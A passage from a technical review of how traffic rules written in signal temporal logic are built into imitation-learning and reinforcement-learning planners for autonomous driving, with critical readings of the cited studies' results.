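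A rule score can help with both problems because it can be computed without a recorded driver for any trajectory the network produces, including a crash. Engineers use such scores to add a penalty to the loss, to choose or generate better examples for the network to copy, or to guide the network's plans on the road without changing the network itself.

### Early tests on other people's driving

Some early work on rule penalties dealt with predicting the motion of other vehicles, which also involves imitating recorded trajectories. *Differentiable Logic Layer for Rule Guided Trajectory Prediction* (Li, Rosman and colleagues, 2020) added a logic layer to a standard prediction network. The layer adjusts the predicted trajectory 15 times in the direction that raises its smooth robustness. The formula required the car to stay near the lane centre, stay close to the original prediction, and hold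 its speed unless a stop sign, traffic light or crossing lay ahead.

On nuScenes, a set of recorded drives from Boston and Singapore, the layer cut the average prediction error by 5.3% and the largest error by 11%. It also made some accurate predictions worse, because the drivers had not followed the rules. Fitting the formula's tolerances to the recordings during training can reduce this problem. In one lane change, 20 rounds of fitting widened the permitted distance from the lane centre from 0.1 m to 1.32 m. Such fitting is reasonable for prediction, but in a planner it would loosen a rule to permit whatever drivers do.

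*Vehicle Trajectory Prediction Using Generative Adversarial Network* (Li, Rosman and colleagues, 2021) compared two ways of using a temporal-logic formula in a generative adversarial network, in which a generator produces trajectories and a discriminator learns to distinguish them from recorded ones. Adding a penalty for rule violations to the generator's loss raised the mean error from 2.83 m to 2.91 m. Giving the discriminator the robustness of every part of the formula as extra inputs lowered the error to 2.53 m.

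The penalty did worse because it pushes every prediction towards the rules, even when the driver didn't follow them. Only 80.4% of the training samples satisfied the formula, which required cars to stay within 2 m of the lane centre and to drive slower than 1 m/s within 10 m of a stop sign, crossing or traffic light. The formula doesn't account for the colour of the light, so in some of the other samples the driver was probably going through legally on green.

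A planner should follow the rules even where the recorded driver did not, so the added rules are meant to push it away from the recording in those places. A planner that follows the rules more closely can therefore do worse in an open-loop test that measures distance from the recording.

### A rule penalty in the planner's loss

In *Learning to Explain While Planning*, Ye, Lv and colleagues (2026) added rule costs to Diffusion Planner, an existing diffusion model that generates trajectories for the ego vehicle and the traffic around it. They call the result the Rule-Aligned Diffusion Planner (RADP). They froze the trained network's weights and trained only small add-on matrices in the part that generates the trajectories.

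Each cost starts from z, the amount by which the plan breaks a rule at one time step. It is positive for a violation and negative if there is room to spare. The penalty is:

penalty = [ (1/β) · log(1 + e^(βz/σ)) ]², with β = 10

This is a smooth version of the function that equals (z/σ)² when z is positive and zero otherwise. The constant σ sets the scale, for example 0.5 m for clearances and 1 m/s for speeds.

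For collisions, z is the required clearance minus the actual clearance between the two vehicles. If c is the speed in m/s at which they are closing, then, in metres:

required clearance = 0.5 + 0.8·c + c²/8

A car closing at 5 m/s needs about 7.6 m of distance. The penalty is 0.005 at that distance, 1 at half a metre closer, and 4 at a metre closer. Squaring concentrates training on large violations, so slight ones get little correction.

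The required clearance is much shorter than the legal one. In the earlier example, a car at 30 m/s behind one at 25 m/s needed 26.2 m under the German safe-distance formula. The term c²/8 covers only the distance needed to slow to the other car's speed, so it assumes the other car will not brake. If both cars drive at the same speed, c is zero and the required clearance shrinks to half a metre. RADP could therefore bring its collision cost close to zero while tailgating.

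RADP has six such costs, which Ye and colleagues call rule channels:

| Channel | What incurs a cost | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Collision | Too little clearance for the closing speed | 2.5 |
| Lane | Part of the car crosses the edge of its route corridor | 0.8 |
| Speed | Speed above the legal limit | 0.8 |
| Kinematics | Acceleration, braking or steering beyond fixed physical limits | 0.5 |
| Comfort | Abrupt changes in acceleration or steering | 0.8 |
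| Goal | Too little progress along the route | 1.5 |

These are differentiable rule penalties rather than full STL formulas. They have no "until" operator and no exceptions, such as the 3-second grace period after a cut-in. Most of them also average the penalty over the plan, whereas STL's "always" operator scores the plan by its worst moment. With averaging, exceeding the speed limit by 2 m/s for a tenth of the plan gets the same penalty as exceeding it by 0.63 m/s throughout. The collision channel is closer to "always" because its average gives extra weight to the most dangerous moments.

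None of the six channels is specific to traffic lights. When the light ahead is red, the goal channel moves its target to 2 m before the stop line, so a plan gains nothing by running the light, but no channel penalizes crossing the line.

The rule penalties differ widely in size, so Ye and colleagues divide each by a running average of its recent values. Each penalty then averages about 1, and its weight sets its relative influence. Training minimises the imitation loss plus 0.004 times the weighted sum of the penalties, so the six rules together add only about 0.03 to the loss on average. As violations of a rule become rarer, its running average falls, so each remaining violation adds more to the loss.

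### What the rules changed

Ye and colleagues tested RADP in nuPlan's closed-loop simulator with reactive traffic, where the other vehicles respond to the ego vehicle. One of their test sets, test14-hard, is deliberately difficult. *Rethinking Imitation-based Planner for Autonomous Driving* (2023) defines it by running a leading rule-based planner on 100 scenarios of each of 14 types and keeping the 20 of each type in which the planner did worst.

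The table shows the scores on this set, where higher is better. "Time to collision" measures how well the planner avoids near misses. One control had the same fine-tuning without any rules, and another version had the rules but no normalisation. The last column shows the original planner with a collision cost steering its plans at run time.

| Score | Original planner | Fine-tuned, no rules | RADP | Rules not normalised | Run-time guidance |
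|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall | 68.94 | 69.20 | 70.62 | 67.78 | 59.92 |
| Collision | 86.95 | 88.42 | 92.10 | 85.11 | 76.65 |
| Time to collision | 79.78 | 81.62 | 83.46 | 77.57 | 68.75 |
| Drivable area | 94.85 | 95.96 | 95.59 | 93.75 | 90.44 |
| Progress | 92.65 | 90.44 | 90.07 | 93.38 | 95.96 |
| Speed limit | 97.39 | 98.37 | 98.29 | 95.93 | 96.00 |
| Comfort | 85.29 | 86.03 | 85.29 | 84.56 | 60.66 |

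RADP raised the collision score from 86.95 to 92.10, while progress fell from 92.65 to 90.07. The rules seem to have caused little of this slowdown, because fine-tuning without them, as a control, already lowered progress to 90.44. They account for only 0.37 of the 2.58 points lost on progress, but for 3.68 of the 5.15 points gained on collisions, which corresponds to about ten of the roughly 280 scenarios.

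The control also shows that the speed rule had no visible effect, since the speed-limit score rose by about one point whether or not the loss included the rule. The drivable-area score was slightly higher without the rules. On this test set, the only benefit of the six rules was fewer collisions and near misses. Even this is uncertain, because Ye and colleagues list a single random seed for the fine-tuning, and changing only the seed might also shift the scores by a few points.

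Normalisation was essential. Without it, the planner had more collisions than the original, and only its progress score improved, which suggests that the goal cost outweighed the other costs.

Results on the other test sets were mixed. On test14-random, which samples the same 14 scenario types at random, the overall score rose from 82.82 to 84.48. On val14, the collision score improved from 92.98 to 94.01, but progress dropped from 96.60 to 94.90, which lowered the overall score from 82.70 to 81.37. Ye and colleagues report the control only for test14-hard, so either the rules or the fine-tuning could have caused the lower overall score on val14. When the other vehicles did not react to the ego vehicle, RADP scored slightly below the original planner on both val14 and test14-hard.

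### Do the rule gradients explain the driving?

RADP outputs a "pressure" for each rule along with the plan. Ye and colleagues define it as the size of the gradient of the rule's cost with respect to the planned trajectory, scaled so that the six rules are comparable. A high collision pressure means that a small change to the plan would change the collision cost a lot. Computing the exact gradients while driving would nearly double the planning time, from 251 to 465 ms, so they trained a small network to estimate the pressures from the planner's internal state with no measurable added delay.

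They then checked whether high pressure precedes collisions and rule violations. For each moment of a simulated drive, they compared the estimated pressure with the corresponding risk over the next 2 seconds for collisions, or 8 seconds for rules such as lane keeping and speed. They used a rank correlation, which is 1 if two quantities always rise and fall together and 0 if they are unrelated. On val14, the correlation was 0.16 for collisions, 0.23 for lane departures and 0.30 for speeding. Collisions were 1.6 times as likely as usual after the 10% of moments with the highest collision pressure.

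The pressures predict the risks better than chance, since shuffling them in time brought the correlations down to about zero, but they are too weak to serve as a warning. This is probably because the gradient describes the current plan, which the planner will have replaced many times before the 8 seconds are over. The small network is not the main reason, since its estimates had an average correlation of 0.21 across all seven risks and the exact gradients reached only 0.24.

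It is also doubtful whether the pressures explain the planner's decisions. RADP applies no rules while driving, so a pressure shows how a rule would change the plan, not why the network chose it. To test whether the pressures explain these choices, researchers would have to intervene in the planner and see whether its plans change as the pressures suggest. Ye and colleagues leave this to future work.

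### Better examples to copy

Engineers can train the planner on drives that contain no violations instead of penalising violations. Smirnova, Zinkovich and colleagues (2026) did this for 34 traffic signs in *TrafficSignBench*, using Russian rules and road layouts from Moscow. They gave eight existing planners overrides that force them to obey the sign, such as hard braking before a stop line. They then ran all eight in 23,200 simulated scenarios, discarded every drive that broke the sign's rule or did not reach its destination, and kept the best one or two per scenario.

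They used these drives to fine-tune PlanT-2, an imitation planner. It then obeyed the sign and reached its destination in 72.3% of new closed-loop scenarios, up from 5.9%. The best planner with overrides reached 80.0%. In most of the remaining failures, the fine-tuned planner obeyed the sign but did not arrive, for example because it crashed or left the road. This happened in 24.7% of the test drives, while it broke the sign's rule in 3.4%.

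The original PlanT-2 had no input for traffic signs, so its low starting point shows little about imitation itself. The fine-tuned version had this input and clearly used it. When Smirnova and colleagues removed the sign types, its success rate on a tenth of the test scenarios fell from 72.8% to 15.4%. But none of the planners they compared combined sign inputs with ordinary training data, so the experiment cannot show how much of the improvement came from the lawful examples.

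### Generating examples from a formula

A recording shows only one of the things a driver could have done in a given situation. Meng and Fan (2025), in *Diverse Controllable Diffusion Policy with Signal Temporal Logic*, used STL to generate many alternatives. They wanted to populate simulators with realistic traffic whose driving style the user can adjust.

The researchers wrote a formula with blanks for the speed range, the minimum distance to other vehicles, the permitted distance from the lane centre, the permitted heading angle and the manoeuvre (keeping the lane or changing to the left or right). A student spent four days labelling the manoeuvres in nuScenes recordings. The researchers then filled in the other blanks separately for each recording so that its trajectory satisfied the formula with a robustness of exactly zero.

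As a result, the formula describes how the person drove, not what the law requires. If someone drove at 60 km/h in a 50 km/h zone, the formula for that scene allows 60 km/h. This is useful for simulating different kinds of driver, but a high compliance rate in this study does not mean that the cars obeyed traffic law.

For each scene and each of the three manoeuvres, Meng and Fan started from 64 random sequences of steering and acceleration commands and used gradient descent to reduce how much each sequence violated the temporal-logic formula. This produced about 2.3 million trajectories from 11,763 training scenes. They trained a diffusion model on these trajectories, then added a refinement network that corrects the commands of any plan that still violates the formula.

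They trained one version of the refinement network with a rule loss, using the same margin of 0.5 as in their junction planner. The other version used a diversity loss, which rewards a set of plans for containing many different compliant ones.

They also built their own versions of two earlier methods. TrafficSim adds a rule loss to a variational autoencoder, a simpler kind of generative network. CTG trains a diffusion model without a rule loss, then uses the gradient of the robustness to steer every denoising step. The table gives the share of generated plans that satisfied the formula in an open-loop test on 5,042 scenes, and the time taken to generate them.

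| Method | Compliance | Time (s) |
|---|---|---|
| Diffusion model, original recordings | 7.8% | 0.08 |
| Diffusion model, generated data | 5.0% | 0.08 |
| CTG: diffusion model with run-time guidance | 26.7% | 13.58 |
| Autoencoder, generated data | 1.8% | 0.04 |
| TrafficSim: autoencoder with rule loss | 33.5% | 0.04 |
| Refinement network, rule loss | 57.3% | 0.17 |
| Refinement network, diversity loss | 44.2% | 0.17 |
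| Refinement network, diversity loss, run-time guidance | 54.4% | 0.79 |
| Gradient descent on each trajectory, no network | 74.6% | 36.21 |

Training on the generated data lowered compliance from 7.8% to 5.0% for the diffusion model and from 7.7% to 1.8% for the autoencoder. The data did add the intended variety, since the diffusion model's compliant plans covered about twice as much road as before.

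Compliance was probably low partly because the optimisation had no margin, since gradient descent stopped as soon as a trajectory's robustness reached zero. The lack of a margin had also led to more violations in Meng and Fan's junction task. The optimisation also failed about a quarter of the time (last row). Smirnova and colleagues, by contrast, discarded every drive that failed their check.

Adding a rule loss helped far more, raising the autoencoder's compliance from 1.8% to 33.5% on the same data. The refinement network reached 57.3% compliance with the rule loss and 44.2% with the diversity loss. The published formula for the diversity loss includes compliance only as a yes-or-no factor, which gradient descent cannot use to repair a plan that breaks the rules. With the diversity loss, however, the compliant plans covered about a fifth more road. At least one plan complied in 81.7% of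 scenes with the rule loss and in 78.2% with the diversity loss, so the compliance gap is much smaller if the planner can choose among its plans.

### Using rules to decide what to record

Formulas can also show where a planner needs more examples. Shah and colleagues wrote three STL properties for a car crossing a junction in the CARLA driving simulator while another car rushes through: the crossing car does not collide, does not stop and does not brake abruptly. Each property can be true or false, so every drive has one of eight outcomes.

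Their method runs the imitating network in many versions of the junction and finds where the network's outcomes differ from the expert's. Suppose the expert avoided a collision and kept to the speed limit in ten cases, and the network had the same outcome in eight of them. Situations with this outcome then get a weight of 0.2, the share of mismatches. The higher the weight, the more likely the method is to collect new expert drives in such situations.

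After two rounds, the network matched the expert's rare outcomes much more often than networks trained on other selections of data. It matched 45% of the drives in which the expert braked abruptly and collided without halting, while the three comparison methods matched none. For the most common outcome, in which all three properties held, it matched 94%, about the same as the others.

As the example shows, the method teaches the network to crash when the expert crashes, and the expert collided in 174 of the 500 test drives. Shah and colleagues intended the network to copy mistakes, since one use they propose is modeling a student driver. To train a lawful planner, the method would need an expert, such as the planners with overrides in TrafficSignBench, that obeys the rules in the unusual situations the method selects.

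### Steering a finished planner

Rules can also be applied to a network's plans after training. In *Follow The Rules*, Aloor, Patrikar and colleagues (2022) used an STL formula to guide a search through an imitation policy's options. They tested it on small aircraft, not cars. At airfields without a control tower, pilots should fly three legs of a rectangular pattern before landing, but recordings show that they often vary it. The formula required the aircraft to pass through the regions for the three legs in order.

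The search simulates sequences of manoeuvres from a library of 30. It favours manoeuvres that have a high probability under the imitation policy, lead to places where pilots often fly, or give the path high robustness. For the better of two policies, adding the robustness term raised the share of flights that reached their destination from 0.1 to 0.7 over 100 random pairs of start and destination. The average STL score, on a normalised scale, rose from 0.4 to 0.8.

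These gains do not isolate the effect of the rules, because the formula for take-offs requires only that the aircraft eventually reach its destination region, which helps the search navigate. The approach lets an engineer change the formula without retraining the policy. However, the search only prefers compliant paths, and Aloor and colleagues state that it does not guarantee compliance.

A driving system can also rely more on a rule-based planner when a scene is less like the network's training data. *RuleFuser* (Patrikar, Veer and colleagues, 2024) gives a network and a rule-based planner the same list of candidate trajectories. The rule-based planner scores the trajectories with seven STL rules in order of priority and divides a fixed number of votes among them based on the scores. The network adds its own votes, and adds more when the scene is more like its training data.

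Suppose the rules give 80 votes to stopping and 20 to driving on. In a familiar scene, the network might add 50 votes for stopping and 850 for driving on, so the car drives on. In an unfamiliar scene, it might add only 1 vote for stopping and 9 for driving on, so the car stops.

Patrikar and colleagues treated Boston as familiar and Singapore as unfamiliar. In unfamiliar scenes, combining the imitation planner with traffic rules improved safety measures by an average of 38% over the imitation planner alone. The combination helps in situations that are missing from the training data, but it doesn't correct bad habits in that data. If drivers in the training city regularly speed, the car will speed there too, because the combined planner relies mostly on the imitation network in familiar scenes.

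### Training with rules or guiding at run time?

Engineers can steer diffusion planners more directly by using the gradient of a rule score, as Kapoor and colleagues did. The two diffusion studies had opposite results with this kind of guidance.

Ye and colleagues found that steering the original planner with a collision cost made it perform worse. On test14-hard, its collision score fell from 86.95 to 76.65 and its comfort score from 85.29 to 60.66, while its planning time more than doubled, to 571 ms.

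Meng and Fan found that traffic-rule guidance during the last five denoising steps raised compliance from 44.8% to 76.3% in a closed-loop test. Planning time rose from 0.06 to 0.38 s, which still fits within the half second between decisions. CTG, which applies guidance at every denoising step, took 9.3 s.

| Method in closed loop | Compliant plans | Collisions in 26 trials | Trials ending out of lane |
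|---|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder | 7.6% | 10 | 4 |
| TrafficSim | 31.1% | 7 | 2 |
| Diffusion model | 16.8% | 3 | 0 |
| CTG | 70.4% | 3 | 0 |
| Meng and Fan, no guidance | 44.8% | 5 | 4 |
| Meng and Fan, guidance | 76.3% | 2 | 0 |

Meng and Fan's two lowest collision rates, 0.077 and 0.115, differ by a single trial out of 26, so the test is too small to rank the safer methods. The plain diffusion model had fewer collisions than the unguided refinement network, although far fewer of its plans complied with the rules.

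The compliance column counts all the plans a method generated, not only those the car followed. At every step, each method produced 64 plans, and the car carried out the first action of the one with the highest robustness. The rules therefore helped every method in the table at run time, and a low share of compliant plans does little harm to the driving as long as one of the 64 is good. For this test, Meng and Fan also set the blanks in the formula to the widest values found in the training data, which made the rules as lenient as possible.

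Several differences between the studies could explain the conflict. Meng and Fan evaluated guidance with the same formula they used to produce it, so an improvement was likely. Ye and colleagues used nuPlan's scores, which are separate from the cost they used for guidance. Their comparison was also uneven, since RADP trained with six rules while the guidance had only one, a collision cost. That cost alone does not discourage sudden swerves or hard braking, and the low comfort score suggests that the car did both often.

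The form of the output probably matters as well. Meng and Fan's model outputs steering and acceleration commands within fixed limits, and a vehicle model turns them into a path, so the modelled car can still drive the path after any correction. Diffusion Planner outputs positions and headings directly, so a gradient can push a few points out of line with the rest. If guidance makes some of Meng and Fan's 64 plans worse, the selection step can also discard them.

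Meng and Fan's open-loop results are closer to those of Ye and colleagues. The refinement network trained with the rule loss satisfied the formula more often without guidance (57.3%) than the diversity version did with it (54.4%), and took less than a quarter of the time. In a simpler task, predicting how a person walks around an approaching robot, TrafficSim's rule loss reached 96.6% compliance and CTG's guidance reached 66.5%. In closed-loop driving, CTG did better, with 70.4% to TrafficSim's 31.1%. These two methods use different kinds of network, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the rules. A cleaner test would run the refinement network trained with the rule loss in closed-loop driving, with and without guidance, but Meng and Fan tested only the diversity version there.

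## How does a temporal-logic rule become a reinforcement-learning reward?

A reinforcement-learning policy learns to follow a traffic rule only if following it increases the policy's reward. *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (Abouelazm, Michel and Zöllner, 2024) found that most published driving rewards cover only basic rules, such as staying in the lane and keeping to the speed limit. A program can check both from a single moment of driving. Many other rules, including the German safe-distance rule, also depend on what happened earlier.

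A reward doesn't have to be differentiable, so training can use the exact robustness score without smoothing. But reinforcement learning assigns rewards to single steps, which is difficult with a temporal rule because its score depends on a whole stretch of driving.

### The same moment can be lawful or unlawful

Reinforcement learning trains a policy to maximize the expected sum of rewards, usually counting later rewards a little less. Standard methods assume that each reward depends only on the current state, which is known as the Markov property.

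The safe-distance rule violates this assumption. In the earlier example, the ego vehicle drove at 30 m/s behind a car doing 25 m/s and needed a gap of 26.2 m. Suppose the gap is 24 m. The rule allows 3 seconds to restore the distance after another car cuts in, so the verdict depends on the past:

| What happened before | Verdict now |
|---|---|
| No car cut in | Violation |
| The car in front cut in 1 s ago | Compliant |
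| The car in front cut in 4 s ago | Violation |

The positions and speeds are identical in all three cases, so a reward computed from them alone must be identical too. The best action also differs. With 2 seconds left, braking at 1.5 m/s² is enough, because it restores the gap after about 1.2 seconds. With half a second left, the car has to brake at about 2.3 m/s². A policy that cannot distinguish these two cases will brake harder than necessary with 2 seconds left or too gently with half a second left.

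In *Q-Learning for Robust Satisfaction of Signal Temporal Logic Specifications*, Aksaray, Jones and colleagues (2016) point out that the right action depends on the time left, even for a rule with no exceptions. A robot that has to enter a region before a deadline must head straight there when one step remains, but it can go somewhere else first if it has plenty of time.

### One reward at the end of the drive

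An engineer can wait until the drive is over and give its robustness as a single reward, which avoids having to score individual moments. This rewards exactly the behavior the formula specifies. The exact score is generally not available earlier, because robustness is defined only for a trajectory that covers the formula's whole time span.

Giving a single reward for the whole drive slows learning. A 40-second drive with a decision every 0.1 s contains 400 decisions, and the learning algorithm has to infer from that one reward which of them mattered. The reward also still depends on the drive's history. Two drives can end in the same state with different rewards, so a network that predicts the reward from the current state alone will be wrong about at least one of them.

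### Adding history to the state

Aksaray and colleagues restored the Markov property by including recent states in the current one. For a formula of the form "always φ" or "eventually φ", the new state covers as many steps as it takes to evaluate φ, so φ has a score at every step. At 0.1 s per step, a 3-second window needs 31 states.

These scores still have to be turned into a sum, because "always" takes their minimum and reinforcement learning adds rewards up. Log-sum-exp, the smooth approximation used for gradient descent, is the logarithm of a sum. Aksaray and colleagues dropped the logarithm and used the terms of the sum as rewards:

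reward for "always φ" = −e^(−βρ(φ))

reward for "eventually φ" = e^(βρ(φ))

Aksaray and colleagues tested the method on a simulated robot that had to keep visiting two regions of a small grid, each at least once in every two-step window. The robot moved in the intended direction 93% of the time. After 2,000 training episodes, the policy trained on robustness satisfied the formula in 93.6% of trials, compared with 73.2% for a policy whose reward depended only on whether the formula held. They attribute the difference to partial credit for near misses, without which training amounts to a random search until the robot happens to succeed.

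Dropping the logarithm can change which policy is best on average when outcomes are random, although it does not change which single trajectory scores best. With the pass-or-fail reward for "always" and the researchers' setting of β = 50, each violating moment adds a penalty of 1 and each compliant moment adds almost no penalty. Training therefore minimises the average number of violating moments. Suppose one policy breaks the rule for a single moment in every drive, and another breaks it for 20 moments in one drive out of ten. The average penalties are 1 and 2, so training favours the first policy, which never completes a lawful drive, over the second, which does so 90% of the time. Aksaray and colleagues state a theorem that limits the loss from their approximation, but they assume in the proof that removing the logarithm leaves the best policy unchanged, which is false in examples like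 this one.

History also makes the learning problem much larger, because a system with m states has up to m^τ histories of τ steps. *Tractable Reinforcement Learning of Signal Temporal Logic Objectives* (Venkataraman, Aksaray and Seiler, 2020) replaces the history with one counter, called a flag, for each part of the formula. For "eventually", the flag jumps to 1 when the condition holds and counts down to 0 over the time window. For "always", it counts up while the condition holds and drops to 0 when the condition fails. The table gives the training times for a patrol task like the one above, on a grid of 36 cells.

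| Steps of history needed | Full history | Flags |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 21 min | 6 min |
| 5 | 290 min | 18 min |
| 6 | Out of memory | 24 min |

If a traffic situation has 1,000 possible states, there are up to 10⁹³ possible 31-step histories. Replacing the history with a flag that records a recent cut-in would reduce the total to 31,000. The flags handle only formulas with limited nesting, and the method keeps the exponential rewards and their side effect.

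A 31-step window makes a neural network's input only 31 times as long, because the network does not store a table entry for every history. It still has to learn which parts of the input matter. Timing margins, which require a policy to still satisfy a formula if events shift in time, need even more history. *Synthesis of Temporally-Robust Policies for Signal Temporal Logic Tasks using Reinforcement Learning* (2023) covers such policies, and the state has to include enough extra steps to cover the shift.

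### Paying the robustness at every step

Reward shaping adds extra rewards that guide a policy along the way. If a traffic rule shapes the reward in the obvious way, by adding the inner formula's robustness at each step, high scores can offset a violation in the sum. The scores in the braking example (+3.81, +1.31, −1.19, +0.55 and +2.66) add up to +7.14. A car that complied by 1 m at every step would score only +5, so training to maximize the total would favor the violation.

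Using the change in the lowest score so far as the reward avoids this. In the example, the rewards would be +3.81, −2.50, −2.50, 0 and 0, which add up to −1.19, the exact score of "always". The state needs only one extra number, the lowest score so far. But after one bad violation, milder ones add no penalty, so the policy has little incentive to drive lawfully for the rest of the episode.

Summing reward terms can also distort the balance between rules and other goals. Abouelazm and colleagues describe a car whose path is blocked by an obstacle. If the penalty is 1 for each second of waiting and 50 for a crash, driving into the obstacle gives a smaller total penalty than waiting for more than 50 seconds.

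Rules with long time windows also have uncertain scores until the window closes. Gómez Ruiz, Dang and Donzé (2026), in *On Tackling Complex Tasks with Reward Machines and Signal Temporal Logics*, use a monitor that computes the lowest and highest scores still possible given the drive so far. They argue that these bounds give little information about a formula covering a whole episode until the episode ends, so they use such formulas only for testing and train with formulas that cover a few steps.

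### Reward machines

A reward machine is an automaton that can give a reward or penalty when it moves from one stage to another. Events trigger these moves. The policy receives the current stage along with observations of the traffic, so its input includes the part of the history that affects the reward. For the safe-distance rule, the stages could be "normal", "recovering after a cut-in" and "in violation".

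Ordinary reward machines track the order of events but not the time between them, so they cannot express the 3-second limit directly. *About Time* (Roy, Majumdar and colleagues, 2025) adds clocks to them. A cut-in would start a clock and move the machine to "recovering". If the car restored the gap within 3 seconds, the machine would return to "normal"; otherwise it would impose a penalty. Once a clock passes the longest time limit in the machine, its exact reading no longer matters. At 0.1 s per step, the 3-second clock therefore needs 32 values: 0 to 30 steps, and "expired".

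The clocks also let training reuse experience. After each step, Roy and colleagues' algorithm calculates the reward it would have received with other clock readings and learns from those cases too. This consistently raised rewards in their tests, which used small standard problems such as a taxi on a grid.

Gómez Ruiz and colleagues use short STL formulas to trigger the moves between stages. In one task, the policy had to balance a pole on a moving cart while taking the cart to region A and then region B. The reward was 1 per step at the start, 2 after reaching A, and 10 per step in B. Some policies stayed at the reward of 2 and never went on to B. Gómez Ruiz's team added a second machine that ended the episode if the cart stayed on A's side for 300 steps. With this change, the policy learned the full task in all ten training runs.

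They also trained a car in highway-env, a simple motorway simulator, to avoid collisions, drive fast and prefer the right lane. One formula detected when the car stayed within a set distance of a car in front for 10 steps in a row. Others detected driving slowly or staying out of the right lane for 10 steps. After every 100,000 training steps, they ran 100 test drives and checked all the formulas.

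Gómez Ruiz and colleagues report this experiment only as training curves for different rewards and penalties. Performance improved with every setting, and a harsher penalty for staying out of the right lane made policies more likely to return to it, so an engineer can steer the policy through the machine. But the highway experiment did not compare the machine with an ordinary reward, so it cannot show that the machine works better. A car can also avoid triggering the "too long" formula by dropping back for a single step before the window is complete.

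These machines must be designed by hand, but *Reward Machines for Signal Temporal Logic* (Bozkurt, Zhang and Motai, 2026) derives one from any STL formula. Whenever an event starts a new deadline, the machine adds a clock to a list, and the policy receives the whole list as input. In the experiments, the list had room for 50 clocks. If the list is full, the machine drops the new clock and withholds that deadline's share of the reward, as if the car had missed it.

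They tested the method on four simulated robot arms and hands and a cart with a pole, not on driving. In each task, a measured position had to rise above 3 and later fall below −3, while staying between −6 and 6. A harder version also required a return to the central region within 30 steps of each visit to a target, much like the duty to restore a gap. For comparison, the researchers trained policies on the robustness at each step. These policies either received the last 5, 50 or 500 positions or used a recurrent network, which learns what to remember.

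Without the deadline, the reward-machine policies quickly reached a 100% satisfaction rate, and the other policies matched them on only one robot arm. When the deadline was added, the reward-machine policies stayed at or near 100%, while the others did much worse. Missing information can't fully explain the gap, because episodes lasted at most 500 steps and one of the comparison policies had access to all of them. The reward machine changed both the memory and the reward, so the experiment doesn't show which mattered more.

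Bozkurt and colleagues also prove that a policy that earns the maximum total reward of 1 is certain to satisfy the formula. The result applies to few practical cases, because the maximum requires full reward at every step and the machine gives only part of it while a deadline is running. A car that recovers its gap in time after a cut-in still earns less than 1, so the theorem does not cover it.

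### Limits on rule violations

Rule rewards usually compete with a reward for progress, and the engineer has to choose their weights. If the rule's weight is too low, the car speeds; if it is too high, the car may not move. A Lagrange multiplier is a weight that training adjusts automatically. The engineer sets a limit d on the average cost of violations, and training updates the weight λ after each round:

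new λ = max(0, λ + α·(J − d))

Here J is the measured average cost and α is a step size. If the limit is 0.1, the measured cost is 0.3 and α is 0.01, the weight rises by 0.002 per round. Once the cost falls below the limit, the weight shrinks, which shifts training back toward making progress.

This changes what the rule means. "Always" allows no violations, but a limit on the average allows rare or mild ones unless the limit is zero.

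*Integrating LTL Constraints into PPO for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) applies this method to rules in linear temporal logic (LTL). An automaton tracks each rule and outputs a penalty when the car breaks it. The policy receives the automaton's stage as input, as with a reward machine. The training algorithm is PPO, a widely used reinforcement-learning method that keeps each change to the policy small.

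An LTL formula can easily fail to capture the intent of a rule. One of Zhang and colleagues' example formulas requires that after a car enters a junction, the light eventually turns green. A car that drives through on red satisfies this formula as soon as the light turns green.

Each method had three training runs of 100,000 steps in the CARLA driving simulator. The last row of the table shows a control with a loose collision limit and no temporal rules.

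| Method | Collision rate | Number of collisions | Route completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 0.262 ± 0.115 | 8.0 | 1.3% |
| PPO with multiplier, no LTL | 0.233 ± 0.089 | 103.0 | 7.7% |
| LTL rules, strict limit | 0.143 ± 0.110 | 154.3 | 7.7% |
| LTL rules, relaxed limit | 0.170 ± 0.148 | 10.0 | 23.6% |
| Collision limit only | 0.193 ± 0.081 | 9.3 | 26.9% |

Zhang and colleagues emphasise that the strict version cut the collision rate by 45% compared with plain PPO. This could easily be chance, since there were three runs and their results varied widely. But the number of collisions rose from 8.0 to 154.3, and the researchers cite a similar number, 164.3, as a sign of reckless driving in a competing method.

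Other details make it doubtful that the temporal rules caused the improvement. Without the collision rule, the collision rate was 0.159, close to the strict version's. The control without temporal rules completed slightly more of the route than the best version with them, although its results varied widely. In the relaxed version, the multiplier had fallen to 0.00 by the end of training, so the rules were no longer influencing the policy. The strict version had an average cost of 0.25, far above its limit of 0.02. None of the policies completed much of the route, so the experiment provides little evidence about lawful driving over a normal trip.

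Zhang and colleagues prove a convergence theorem that bounds how far training stays, on average, from a point where small changes to the policy and the multiplier no longer help. The theorem does not guarantee that the policy obeys the rules. The bound also does not shrink to zero with longer training, because it includes a term that grows with the largest possible gap between the violation cost and its limit.

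### Predicting violations beyond the planning horizon

Rule rewards can also improve a conventional planner, which chooses the candidate trajectory that scores best. Huang and colleagues worked with a planner that looks 2 seconds ahead and replans every half second. It can evaluate a traffic rule over those 2 seconds, but it cannot detect a violation 2.1 seconds ahead, and by the time it can, it may be too late to prevent it. In their example, a car approaches a no-overtaking sign while overtaking a long truck. Every 2-second plan looks lawful until the car is too close to the sign to return to the right lane in time.

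Many reinforcement-learning methods train two networks, an actor that chooses actions and a critic that estimates the total future reward from each state. Huang and colleagues replaced the actor with the planner and trained only the critic, using rule robustness as the reward. A low estimate means violations are likely later. The planner adds the negative of this estimate to a trajectory's cost, so it avoids states likely to lead to violations beyond its planning horizon. If the discount factor of 0.99 applies to each 0.1 s step, a violation 10 seconds ahead has 37% of the weight of an immediate one.

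This division of labour also keeps the untrained network from steering the car. A randomly initialised actor would often leave the road before learning anything, whereas the planner proposes only feasible trajectories from the start.

The study used 100 scenarios from highD, the drone recordings of German motorways, and three rules:

| Rule | Requirement |
|---|---|
| R_G1 | Keep a safe distance, with time to recover after a cut-in |
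| R_I2 | Do not drive faster than traffic in the lanes to the left, except in congestion and similar conditions |
| R_I6 | Be in the rightmost lane when passing a no-overtaking sign |

Huang and colleagues wrote R_I6 themselves. The recordings contain no such signs, so they placed one at random in each scenario.

Huang and colleagues trained a critic for each rule separately, for 20,000 steps. After training, an engineer can add several critics to the planner's cost and choose their weights. The three rules are ranked in a rulebook, with R_G1 first and R_I2 last, but training the critics separately did not test what happens when the rules conflict.

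The reward combined robustness, with a weight of 10, and progress, with a weight of 8. Without the progress term, the critic's estimates fell as the car approached its destination, because fewer steps remained in which to collect rewards. This is another side effect of rewarding compliance at every step.

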